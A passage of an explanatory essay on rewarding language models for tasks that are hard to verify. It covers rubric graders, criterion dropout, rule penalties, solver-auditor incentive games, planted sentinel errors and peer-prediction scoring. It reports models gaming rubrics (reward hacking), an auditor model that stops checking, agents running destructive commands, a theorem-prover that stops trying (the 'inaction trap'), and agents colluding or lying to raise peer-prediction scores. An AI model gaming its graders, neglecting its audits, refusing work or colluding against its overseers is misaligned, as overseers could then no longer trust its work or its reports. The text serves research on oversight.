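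Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. When the model met more of the content criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more errors, but the share of its claims that were wrong did not tend to rise.

HealthBench scores would not have revealed this problem. The trained model's score rose by almost half, even though the panel, without a rubric, rated its answers to the same questions slightly below the original model's (4.41 against 4.64). HealthBench is also a checklist, with 76% of its weight on content, so it is useful for checking the grader but poor at detecting what rubrics omit.

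The comparison without a rubric is also biased, because the panel had to give separate marks for conciseness and relevance and look out for false claims, all of which count against a long answer. No doctors or patients compared the answers, and some patients might prefer the thorough version. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain as a matter of taste.

### Why measured qualities crowd out the rest

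This is the problem of the teachers who teach to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong the reward for the measured part of a job should be. If the agent does not mind risk, the best rate of reward for the measured part is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose measured work is worth 10 per unit and unmeasured work is worth 8. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the rate should be 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If it displaces a whole unit, the rate should be only 2. If it displaces a whole unit and unmeasured work is worth 12, the rate is −2, and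 the principal should discourage the measured work even though it is valuable. Noisy measurement and an agent that dislikes risk lower a positive rate further.

The case for flat pay is clearest when a client hires a building contractor and can measure punctuality but not care. If a careless job is worthless, and working on time and working carefully compete for the same hours, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. Any bonus would lead the contractor to focus only on speed. This result assumes the contractor is willing to do some careful work without a bonus, as many people are.

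A language model is limited by the room in its answers and the patience of its readers, rather than by energy. Each extra fact can earn points under the rubric but makes the answer less brief, and the rubric gives almost no credit for brevity. Much like the contractor on a flat fee, the original model was already fairly concise and accurate without any reward from the rubric. Leaving it untrained is the nearest equivalent to that fee, and the panel without the rubric usually preferred the original model's answers.

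Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker does the parts that are easy to measure and another does the rest. That could work for a school, but it helps less with a single medical answer, because completeness and brevity are properties of the same text.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on a different rubric, so their evidence for this explanation is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It also describes a model trained on medical rubrics whose answers covered more criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's. A new reward kept the criteria word for word but counted a group of them only if the answer met every one. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas making answers shorter recovered almost none.

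That result suggests that summing the criteria caused part of the loss. When a reward adds up separate points, a model can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points with advice nobody requested. Grouping the criteria prevents this, but two-thirds of the loss remained, and grouping cannot reward a quality that isn't on the list.

### Knowing when to stop

If a model improves before it starts to exploit the grader, the simplest remedy is to stop training when its quality peaks. The grader's score doesn't reveal that peak because it keeps rising afterward. The panel's score would reveal it, but requires three calls to expensive models for each prompt at each test.

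Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric).

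If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

The gap tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. For the three sizes of model trained on medicine with the weak grader, stopping where the gap peaked lowered the panel score by at most 0.13% relative to the best possible stopping point. Stopping where the grader's score peaked lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, but using it could improve these runs only slightly.

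The early-stopping measure also misses whatever the rubric omits, because its standard is the same model following the same rubric. Under the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the final model lost to the original when the panel judged without a rubric. Early stopping therefore protects against a bad grader much better than against a bad rubric.

Wang and colleagues try to identify from training logs when a model began exploiting a flaw. Their detection agent compares early and late answers, looks for habits that have become more common, and searches for the training step at which they took hold. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs in which the model exploited a flaw. Each run contained only one planted flaw, so real training would be a harder test.

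### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn a trick for satisfying a criterion only if the trick keeps raising its score. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Dropping criteria does not change which answers come out ahead on average, but it makes a lead on one criterion less dependable than an equal lead spread over several. For example, one answer might lead its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an unproven intuition, that this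 extra noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion.

GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, checked their answers on other benchmarks. When no criteria were dropped from the checklist, Claude's score for the largest model on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, and raised the score on the ResearchQA benchmark from 50.4% to 57.4%.

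Dropout helped almost entirely by slowing the decline. On ResearchQA, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the model with dropout fell 16.4. Stopping the ordinary model's training at its 67.5% peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding that peak requires an expensive second grader, which dropout doesn't need.

Dropping half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's performance on the medical questions, and the largest model did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with none dropped. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

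Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria in a rubric both cover clear organisation, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so it removes both half the time. It improved the checked scores further in both fields at every size. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a published method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. A model trained this way scored 27.0% on the medical questions, worse than with the unchanged rubric, perhaps because the method concentrated the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

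Dropping criteria cannot add ones that are missing. Some newer methods edit the checklist itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the checklist before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

### Checks that a program can make

Even an unverifiable task usually has some verifiable parts. In the research summary, for example, a program can check whether the agent gives the right number of participants for a trial. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about images, charts and documents. For each checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot report that value by mistake. A grader handles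 the remaining criteria, about 39% of the total in the training data.

Yu and colleagues tested the grading system on answers built to fool it. When an answer discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, the system wrongly awarded credit 11.5% of the time with the program and 15.1% without it. For answers designed as attacks on the grader, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, so testing only on those would not have shown the program's benefit.

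Models trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. Those benchmarks mostly test questions with correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to advice or marketing. Favouring criteria that a program can check also risks making the model more likely to neglect qualities that a program can't check. Yu and colleagues partly guard against this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails any of these gets no reward, however well it does on the rest.

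In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) use programs to catch bad behaviour. An office agent's software can rarely detect progress, but it can easily detect when the agent phones a customer outside business hours. They keep the reward for finishing the task and subtract a penalty at the exact action that breaks a rule.

They tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. The program penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Over five training runs, the penalised agents averaged 0.66 violations per task, against 3.71 for agents rewarded only for success. They also took about three times as many productive actions, so the penalties had not made them overly cautious. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the test can't show whether a competent agent would sacrifice success to avoid penalties. On simpler simulated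 office tasks, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

Penalties can easily backfire. Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with penalties for failed steps and no reward for success. In all three runs it stopped making serious attempts, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules, a problem they call the inaction trap. They recommend penalising specific actions but never a lack of progress, keeping a reward for the finished job, and giving credit for the correct alternative. The agent can learn from that credit only if it sometimes tries the alternative, so they begin with a few scripted examples.

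For the research summary, a program could penalise the agent for citing a paper it never opened and reward it for opening a paper before citing it. This would deter one kind of fabrication, but not skimming.

Rules of this kind also give the agent little information about what the principal wants. In a simulated airline customer service task, general rules about checking before acting led the agent to avoid making any changes. Rules taken from the airline's policies prevented that, but the agent still did no better than one rewarded only for the outcome. The hard part was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted, and a rule that determined this would amount to a full specification of the task.

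Li and Shi then had the model judge its own conduct in the airline task. Its criticisms predicted failures much better than the policy rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But when they used them as a training reward, the model's success rate fell to zero. A judgement can be good enough to find faults in finished work and still be too easy to exploit as a reward. For this reason, some researchers train the auditor alongside the worker, while others use no trusted grader and score each answer against other agents' answers.

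## Training one model to work and another to audit it

An auditor that learns alongside the worker also needs a reason to do its job. Economists met the same problem with crime and policing. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. In his model, a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. This is the same comparison as the deterrence condition in *Safety Cases*, with p as the chance of conviction and f as the punishment expressed in money.

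For somebody indifferent to risk, only the product of p, the chance of conviction, and f, the size of the punishment, matters. A 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, and it takes fewer police. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous punishment. (The customer who grades one summary in ten thousand and pays $1,000 for a pass applies the same arithmetic.) But the crime data available to him suggested that real offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory, this means they like risk, which makes a moderate chance of conviction worth paying for.

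In Becker's model, the state sets p, the probability that an offender is caught, through its spending on police. When the auditor is a trained model, training in effect sets p, because it makes the auditor check more often when auditing increases its reward and less often when it doesn't.

### The game between solver and auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a study from Princeton, therefore treat the auditor as a second player. The first player, the solver, gives an answer that is either good or bad. The auditor then decides whether to inspect it. In the simplest version an inspection always reveals the truth, and six numbers describe the incentives:

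- Ω is what the solver gains from a bad answer, such as the effort it saves or the approval that a persuasive mistake attracts.
- r_A is the solver's reward when its answer passes an audit or escapes one.
- r_M is its reward, usually negative, when an audit exposes a bad answer.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for exposing a bad answer.
- r_fp is the auditor's penalty for challenging a good answer (a false positive).
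- r_audit is the cost of carrying out an audit.

Let a be the chance of an audit. A good answer earns the solver r_A. A bad one earns Ω + (1 − a)r_A + a × r_M. The two are equal when

a = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

If audits are rarer than this, bad answers pay better, and if they are more common, good answers do.

Now let g be the chance that the answer is good. An audit earns the auditor (1 − g)r_catch − g × r_fp − r_audit on average, and doing nothing earns zero. These are equal when

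g = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the solver does good work with probability g, the auditor checks with probability a, and neither can gain by changing. If the solver always did good work, the auditor would gain nothing by checking and would stop, and then the solver would gain by cutting corners. If the auditor always checked, the solver would always do good work, and the auditor would again gain nothing by checking.

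The table shows the equilibrium for Ω = 0.5, r_A = 1, r_M = −1, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.6, and what happens when one of these values changes.

| Change | Answers audited | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Penalty tripled (r_M from −1 to −3) | 12.5% | 50% |
| Temptation doubled (Ω from 0.5 to 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for a catch tripled (r_catch from 1 to 3) | 25% | 78% |
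| Audits made free (r_audit from 0.2 to 0) | 25% | 62.5% |

Tripling the solver's penalty halves how often the auditor checks, and the work ends up no better. The heavier penalty improves the solver's work at first, but the auditor then finds fewer mistakes and checks less and less, until the solver gains as much from cutting corners as before. Raising the auditor's reward for catching a mistake does improve the work, because the auditor then doesn't cut back on checking until mistakes are rarer.

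### What happens with people

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, derived this result for criminals and police and concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. Agarwal and colleagues call it the paradox of penalties. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the gain from a crime doesn't affect how common it is in equilibrium either.

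People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, ran the game in a laboratory and found that fines did deter. Rauhut and Junker (2009) offer an explanation in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. To reach the equilibrium, each side must anticipate how the other will react to the new penalty, and most people think only a step or two ahead. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing such experiments, report that heavier punishment does reduce inspection, as expected, but that offenders also respond to it more than the theory predicts.

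The paradox also holds only if the auditor's reward does not depend on the solver's penalty. If the auditor instead receives a bounty equal to half the gap between r_A and r_M, lowering r_M from −1 to −3 raises r_catch from 1 to 2, and good work rises from 50% to 69%.

Getting 95% good work in the example requires an r_catch of 15.4, which is easy to set in a training run, but training may never reach the equilibrium. At that point each player's expected reward is the same whatever it does, so it has no incentive to keep its strategy, and learning algorithms often circle such a point without settling. When the auditor checks a lot, the solver's work improves, so the auditor checks less and the work gets worse again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judge rewards by the behaviour they produce in training, and let a controller change them as the two models adapt.

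### Changing the rewards during training

The experiment used programming problems, with separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as solver and auditor. The solver reads a problem and either writes Python code or declines to answer. The auditor sees the problem and the code, and either writes a one-line test meant to expose a bug or declines. Hidden tests then show whether the code was correct and whether the auditor's complaint was justified.

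Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round the solver trained for 75 steps against a frozen auditor, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps against the frozen solver. Both used the same set of rewards, which the controller picked from eight profiles:

| Profile | Difference from the default |
|---|---|
| Default | Solver: 1 for correct code, 0.1 for declining, −1 for a caught mistake, 0.1 for an uncaught one. Auditor: 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm |
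| Medium abstain | Declining earns the solver 0.2 |
| High abstain | Declining earns the solver 0.55 |
| Strict solver | Caught mistakes cost 1.8 and uncaught ones 0.2 |
| Lenient solver | Caught mistakes cost only 0.4 and uncaught ones earn 0.35 |
| Audit-seeking | Catches earn 1.7, false alarms cost less, and silence about bad code costs 0.2 |
| False-positive averse | False alarms cost 1.7 and catches earn 0.75 |
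| Silent-failure penalty | Uncaught mistakes cost the solver 0.55, and the auditor pays 1.25 for a test that misses a bug |

After each round, the controller measured how well the pair served the principal on problems kept out of training. This measure, the principal value, is separate from the rewards. It is highest for correct code, lower but positive for a mistake the auditor catches, slightly positive for declining, and strongly negative for a mistake nobody catches.

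The controller keeps a running average of this value for each profile and gives recent rounds more weight, since a profile that helped a weak solver may not suit a better one. It chooses the next profile by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random number near each average and picks the profile with the highest draw. The draws vary more for profiles it has seldom used lately, so it keeps trying them.

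There were three baselines. In the first, a pair of models trained on the default profile throughout. In the second, another pair trained on a fixed set of rewards, each 0 or 1. In the third, the solver trained alone for the same total number of steps.

The solver was tested on 200 problems, with eight responses to each. Initially, 61.9% of its responses were wrong attempts. With changing rewards, this fell to 28.6%. It changed little in the baselines, ending at 59.8% with the default profile, 60.8% with all-or-nothing rewards and 62.2% for the solver alone.

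The default run failed in the way the theory predicts. As the solver improved and correct code became common, the auditor tested less, and by round 46 it was declining to test 99.7% of the time. The profile made declining very safe. An auditor that declined gained 0.05 if the code was right and lost nothing if it was wrong, whereas one that tested lost 0.15 if it missed a bug and a full point if it raised a false alarm.

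### What produced the improvement

Much of the gain came from the solver learning when to decline. To check whether it declined the right problems, Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every problem. On the problems it would have declined, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% on all problems.

The baselines gave the solver little reason to learn this. In the all-or-nothing and solver-only baselines, declining and answering wrongly both earned zero. With the default profile, declining earned 0.1, the same as an uncaught mistake, so once the auditor stopped flagging answers, a guess could not earn less than declining. In the adaptive run, the rewards averaged over the 80 rounds were about 0.17 for declining and 0.02 for an uncaught mistake. A fixed profile with those averages might have had some of the same effect, but the study did not test one.

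It's also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used every profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. With differences that small, rotating through the profiles in order might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

Still, a reward for declining is not enough by itself. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the problems. With those rewards, it should have attempted any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. The adaptive run produced a balance between guessing at everything and declining nearly everything, which none of the fixed rewards did.

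Training the auditor helped less than training the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different points in the adaptive run. The untrained pair had a principal value of −0.05. Swapping in only the final solver raised this to 0.18, and swapping in only the final auditor raised it to 0.09. A separate run with an auditor less than half the solver's size reached 0.17, which mildly supports the hope that weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

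How often the rewards changed also mattered. With total training held roughly constant, 40 long rounds did better than 80, and 160 short ones did worse. If the rewards change before the models have adapted to them, the controller learns little about whether those rewards work.

The improvement only partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. The adaptive solver gave wrong answers to 56.75% of the 400 problems, against 84% for the solver trained on all-or-nothing rewards. When it attempted a problem, it was right more often than any of the others. But it declined so often that its principal value was lower than the untrained model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a habit of declining that suited the training problems but not the harder new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the solver was forced to answer the problems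 it had declined, 99% of its answers were wrong, so declining lost very little correct code. The principal value also gives credit for mistakes that the auditor catches, which favours a solver that guesses freely.

Each version of the experiment is a single training run, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance. The solver and auditor started as the same model, so they may miss the same bugs. In work without hidden tests, the solver would not be penalized for those bugs.

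### When an audit can be wrong

An audit of a research summary would rely on the opinion of a person or another model, either of which could be mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theory to fallible reviewers. The reviewer only has to reject bad answers more often than good ones, but more auditing is needed to make up for the reviewer's errors.

If the reviewer in the earlier example condemns 80% of bad answers and 30% of good ones, the equilibrium audit rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The share of good work also rises, from 50% to 60%, because the auditor gets credit whenever the reviewer condemns an answer, even wrongly, and so keeps auditing even when more of the work is good.

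The same effect limits how far the principal can raise r_catch, the reward for a catch. Once r_catch passes about 2.1, wrongful condemnations alone make auditing profitable, so the auditor checks every answer. Tripling r_catch to 3, which was the most effective change when audits were accurate, would now lead the auditor to check every answer and condemn 30% of the good ones.

They propose, but have not tested, an arrangement for such tasks that requires less review. The auditor reads every answer and flags the ones it thinks are wrong. The reviewer sees all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, and neither model knows which answers will be sampled. If the reviewer finds a mistake in the sample, both models lose reward, so the auditor can't protect itself by flagging nothing.

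Good work pays in this arrangement when

(r_A − r_M) × (q_M × κ_tp − q_A × κ_fp) > Ω.

Here q_M and q_A are the shares of bad and good answers that reach the reviewer, and κ_tp and κ_fp are the shares of those bad and good answers that the reviewer condemns. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and the reviewer also checks a random tenth of the rest. Then q_M is 0.64 and q_A is 0.28. With the same reviewer as before, the left side is 2 × (0.512 − 0.084), or about 0.86, which is well above the temptation of 0.5. If the auditor stops flagging anything, the left side falls to 0.1 and the solver again gains by giving bad answers. The random sample is therefore far too small to deter the solver by itself, and its main purpose is to keep the auditor working.

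### Why good AI is expensive to check

The silent auditor in the default run resembles the people in many companies who check the output of an AI that is usually right. The better the AI gets, the fewer mistakes they find. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational company might even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps the checkers attentive. An AI whose mistakes occur in predictable places is easier to oversee, since the checkers know where to look.

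Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, made the result more general. An AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p. A worker puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, and catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The submitted answer is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Effort changes this only through p. When the AI is wrong once in a thousand answers, even a perfectly diligent worker can improve accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

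Suppose q(e) = e and effort costs the worker e²/2 dollars per answer. A worker paid R dollars per correct answer will choose e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the principal has to pay $8 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time (p = 0.1), $80 when it is wrong 1% of the time and $800 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Checking only some of the answers doesn't help, because the principal then has to pay more for each one checked to get the same effort.

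Yin and colleagues prove that any payment linear in accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They also prove that under any rule based on accuracy, including bonuses for hitting a target, the expected payment to workers indifferent to risk must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This second bound grows much more slowly, but still without limit. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies it by 3 and the 1/p bound by 100.

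The second proof applies to a single fixed rule that must work at every error rate, so a principal who can revise the rule can avoid its conclusion. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the worker gets $97.50 for a batch of 100 answers, but only if all of them are right. An effort of 0.8 is again the worker's best choice, but the expected payment is now about 80 cents per answer instead of $80. If the AI becomes ten times more accurate, a batch of 1,000 with a bonus ten times larger gives the same result. Judging summaries in pairs saves money in the same way, but much less. The worker must be able to tolerate losing the whole payment over one wrong answer, and the principal must be able to establish whether all 100 answers are right, which is the original problem with unverifiable tasks.

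### Planting mistakes for the checker to find

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to create errors on purpose. With probability ρ, the worker receives a sentinel task, in which the AI's suggestion is wrong and the principal already knows the right answer. A worker who corrects it earns a bonus b. Effort then satisfies

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the worker, q′(e) is the gain in the chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the cost of that effort. The AI's error rate p does not appear. In the worked case the condition reduces to e = ρb, so planting errors in a tenth of the tasks and paying $8 for each one corrected gives an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8, or 64 cents per answer, however accurate the AI becomes. The principal must also pay to prepare the sentinels, and a tenth of the work goes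 on questions it can already answer.

The scheme fails if workers can recognise the planted errors, because they will then check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that earlier workers corrected, since these look exactly like the AI's natural errors. Creating errors by altering correct suggestions is easier to do in bulk but more likely to leave signs that workers can recognise. If workers recognise only some of the planted errors, the incentive is weaker but remains, as long as they think any ordinary task might be a sentinel.

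In simulations on survey and protein data, the scheme needed roughly 70% to 80% less money than methods without sentinels to reach the same statistical precision. The simulated workers were formulas that responded to the bonus as the theory assumes. In a further test on the survey data, they put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the scheme still did better than the other methods. The simulations did not test whether real people would respond in the same way.

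Planted errors should also help with an AI auditor. In the solver and auditor game with r_catch at 3, the auditor keeps checking as long as at least 22% of the answers it sees are bad. If all the bad answers come from the solver, the share of good answers stops rising at 78%. If the principal plants errors in 14% of the answers, 90% of the solver's own answers can be good before the auditor stops checking. With errors planted in 22%, the auditor would keep checking a solver that never made a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues did not plant errors in their experiment, but they compare their random reviews to a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest.

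For the research summary, the consultancy could change the sample size of one trial or delete an important study, and see whether the auditor noticed. Planting a bad judgement about how much weight a small trial deserves would be harder, because the consultancy would first have to be sure which judgement was right. An auditor trained on sentinels may therefore become very good at finding altered numbers but no better at finding bad judgements. Paying checkers to agree with one another would avoid the need for known answers, but two checkers who both accept the AI's suggestion without scrutiny will always agree, and the bound that Yin and colleagues prove applies to this kind of payment too.

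## Scoring answers by how well they predict other agents' answers

Paying checkers to agree also discourages them from reporting anything unusual. Suppose a shopping site pays reviewers whenever their rating matches the next buyer's. Someone who receives a faulty kettle from a seller with excellent reviews still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she can expect to earn more by calling the kettle good. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed instead paying each reviewer for how well her rating predicts the next one, and called this the peer-prediction method.

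The reviewer only gives a rating, and the site uses it to calculate the probability of each rating the next buyer might give. She earns more if the site gave a high probability to the next buyer's actual rating.

Take a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes it can infer that it is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the site paid for agreement, she would pretend to like it too. Miller and colleagues instead pay her the logarithm of the probability that the site gave to the next buyer's rating. If she reports her dislike, the site correctly predicts a 54% chance of a satisfied buyer, and her expected score is

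0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she lies, the site raises its prediction to 71%, and her expected score falls to

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

A logarithmic score is highest on average when the probabilities are correct, so she wants the site to have accurate information. The site can keep the payments positive by adding a fixed sum to each one.

Multiplying the payments gives her a reason to try the product before rating it, though the multiplier may have to be large. In this example, trying the product raises her best expected score by only 0.024. If trying it costs her 10 cents, the site has to pay more than $4 per point.

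The method also works only if the site and the reviewer agree about the odds. If she knows that the seller has just changed factories and the site does not, she may distort her rating to correct the site's prediction. Miller and colleagues suggest letting reviewers report such beliefs too, ideally before they try the product.

### Source, target and expert

A site with a long history of ratings can estimate how likely each rating is, but nobody has a table of odds for paragraphs of advice. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a language model to estimate them. Several participants, which are the models under test, answer the same question. The method then compares their answers using three roles:

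- The source is the participant that the method is scoring.
- The target is another participant.
- The expert is a separate model, often a much weaker one. It estimates the probability of the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.

The source's score is the difference between the two estimates:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

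The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant takes a turn as the source with every other participant as the target, and its final score is the average over these turns. If there are several experts, the average covers them too.

The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from both participants, whom the prompt calls Alice and Bob. It then reads the new question and Alice's answer. A program adds up the log-probabilities the expert assigns to the tokens of Bob's actual answer. Unlike a grader with a rubric, the expert never has to decide whether an answer is good.

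Suppose the question is whether four-day weeks raise output per hour. Before seeing any answers, the expert thinks the target is equally likely to answer yes or no. Any two honest answers agree 80% of the time. When an honest source answers yes, the expert raises its probability of a yes from the target to 80%. The source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the target agrees and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it doesn't. On average it earns

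0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19.

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. The table gives the average for other kinds of source when the target is honest.

| What the source does | Expert takes the answer at face value | Expert knows the source's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always answers yes | −0.22 | 0 |
| Answers the opposite of what it believes | −0.64 | 0.19 |

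An agent that always answers yes earns nothing at best, because an answer that never varies carries no information. Lying greatly lowers an agent's score if the expert believes the lie, but doesn't lower it if the expert knows to reverse the answer.

### The honesty theorem

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of honest answers is. No participant can then raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. The same holds for the experts, which can receive a reward for accurate probabilities, although the experiments did not use one. The proof for participants uses the same reasoning as the kettle example, that a false answer makes the expert's probabilities less accurate on average.

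By the same theorem, no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The average score equals the amount of information that one answer carries about another, and altering an honest answer cannot increase that information. Leaving something out can reduce it, so the method discourages vague answers as well as false ones.

Honesty here means reporting what the model believes. A model with a sincere but mistaken belief still does best by reporting the mistake.

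The shared prior is unrealistic for models trained on different data. A second theorem allows agents to have different priors, provided they all come from the same population, and relies on having many of them. A lie designed to fool one expert or match one peer is less useful against a large and varied pool. The theorem uses a slightly different algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, and requires

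m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

where m is the number of experts and n the number of participants. An agent could still gain up to ε by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, and L₀ limits how far two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ.

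In the yes-or-no example, I₀ is 0.92. If the agents' probabilities never differ by more than about 8%, I₀ and L₀ add up to 1. A principal that accepts a possible gain from lying of 0.1 (half the reward for honesty) and a 5% chance of failure needs 626 participants and 626 experts. The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise both numbers to almost 8,000. Essays would need many more because they have far more possible answers. The experiments used a handful of models, so the theorem is a reason to prefer larger pools but does not show why small ones worked.

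### What an equilibrium does not rule out

Although no agent gains by abandoning honesty alone, several might gain by changing together, and some joint changes cost them nothing.

The simplest is consistent relabelling, in which every participant swaps yes and no. An expert that had learned the convention would predict their answers just as well, and each would still earn 0.19. The principal, reading the answers literally, would be misled whenever the models were right. Models that write ordinary English are unlikely to develop such a code by accident, and a weak expert would probably read their answers literally. But the expert sees earlier answers from the same participants, so it could learn a code if they used one.

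Colluding agents can earn higher rewards than honest ones. Suppose two agents share a secret list of coin flips and answer from it. Their answers always match, so an expert that has noticed this becomes certain of the target's answer once it sees the source's. Each agent earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, more than three times the honest reward. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each report depends only on the agent's own answer.

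Models can all make the same error without coordinating. If every model in the pool has read the same popular but mistaken article about four-day weeks, their honest answers will predict one another very well. Suppose one agent then reads the original trial and realises that the others are wrong. If the expert takes answers at face value, that agent scores −0.92 for the correct answer and 0.47 for repeating the mistake. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can help an expert predict less-informed targets, much as a good student can guess which mistakes classmates will make. The source's answer helps only if it mentions the common mistake or the expert can infer that mistake.

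Agents that all take the same shortcut raise a similar problem. If every agent skims the abstracts, their summaries may predict one another better than careful summaries would, since careful readers notice different things.

### A majority of liars

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when deception is common. They told one, two or three of four copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to give false but convincing answers. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones.

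A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. It still favoured the honest copies when half were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also compared each copy's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. By that measure, honesty led to higher scores overall in every mix.

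These results are reassuring about small groups of liars, but they hardly test collusion. The deceptive copies had the same instructions but didn't plan together, and nobody rewarded them for finding a way to raise their scores. Qiu and colleagues say guarantees against collusion remain an open problem.

### Retraining a deceptive model

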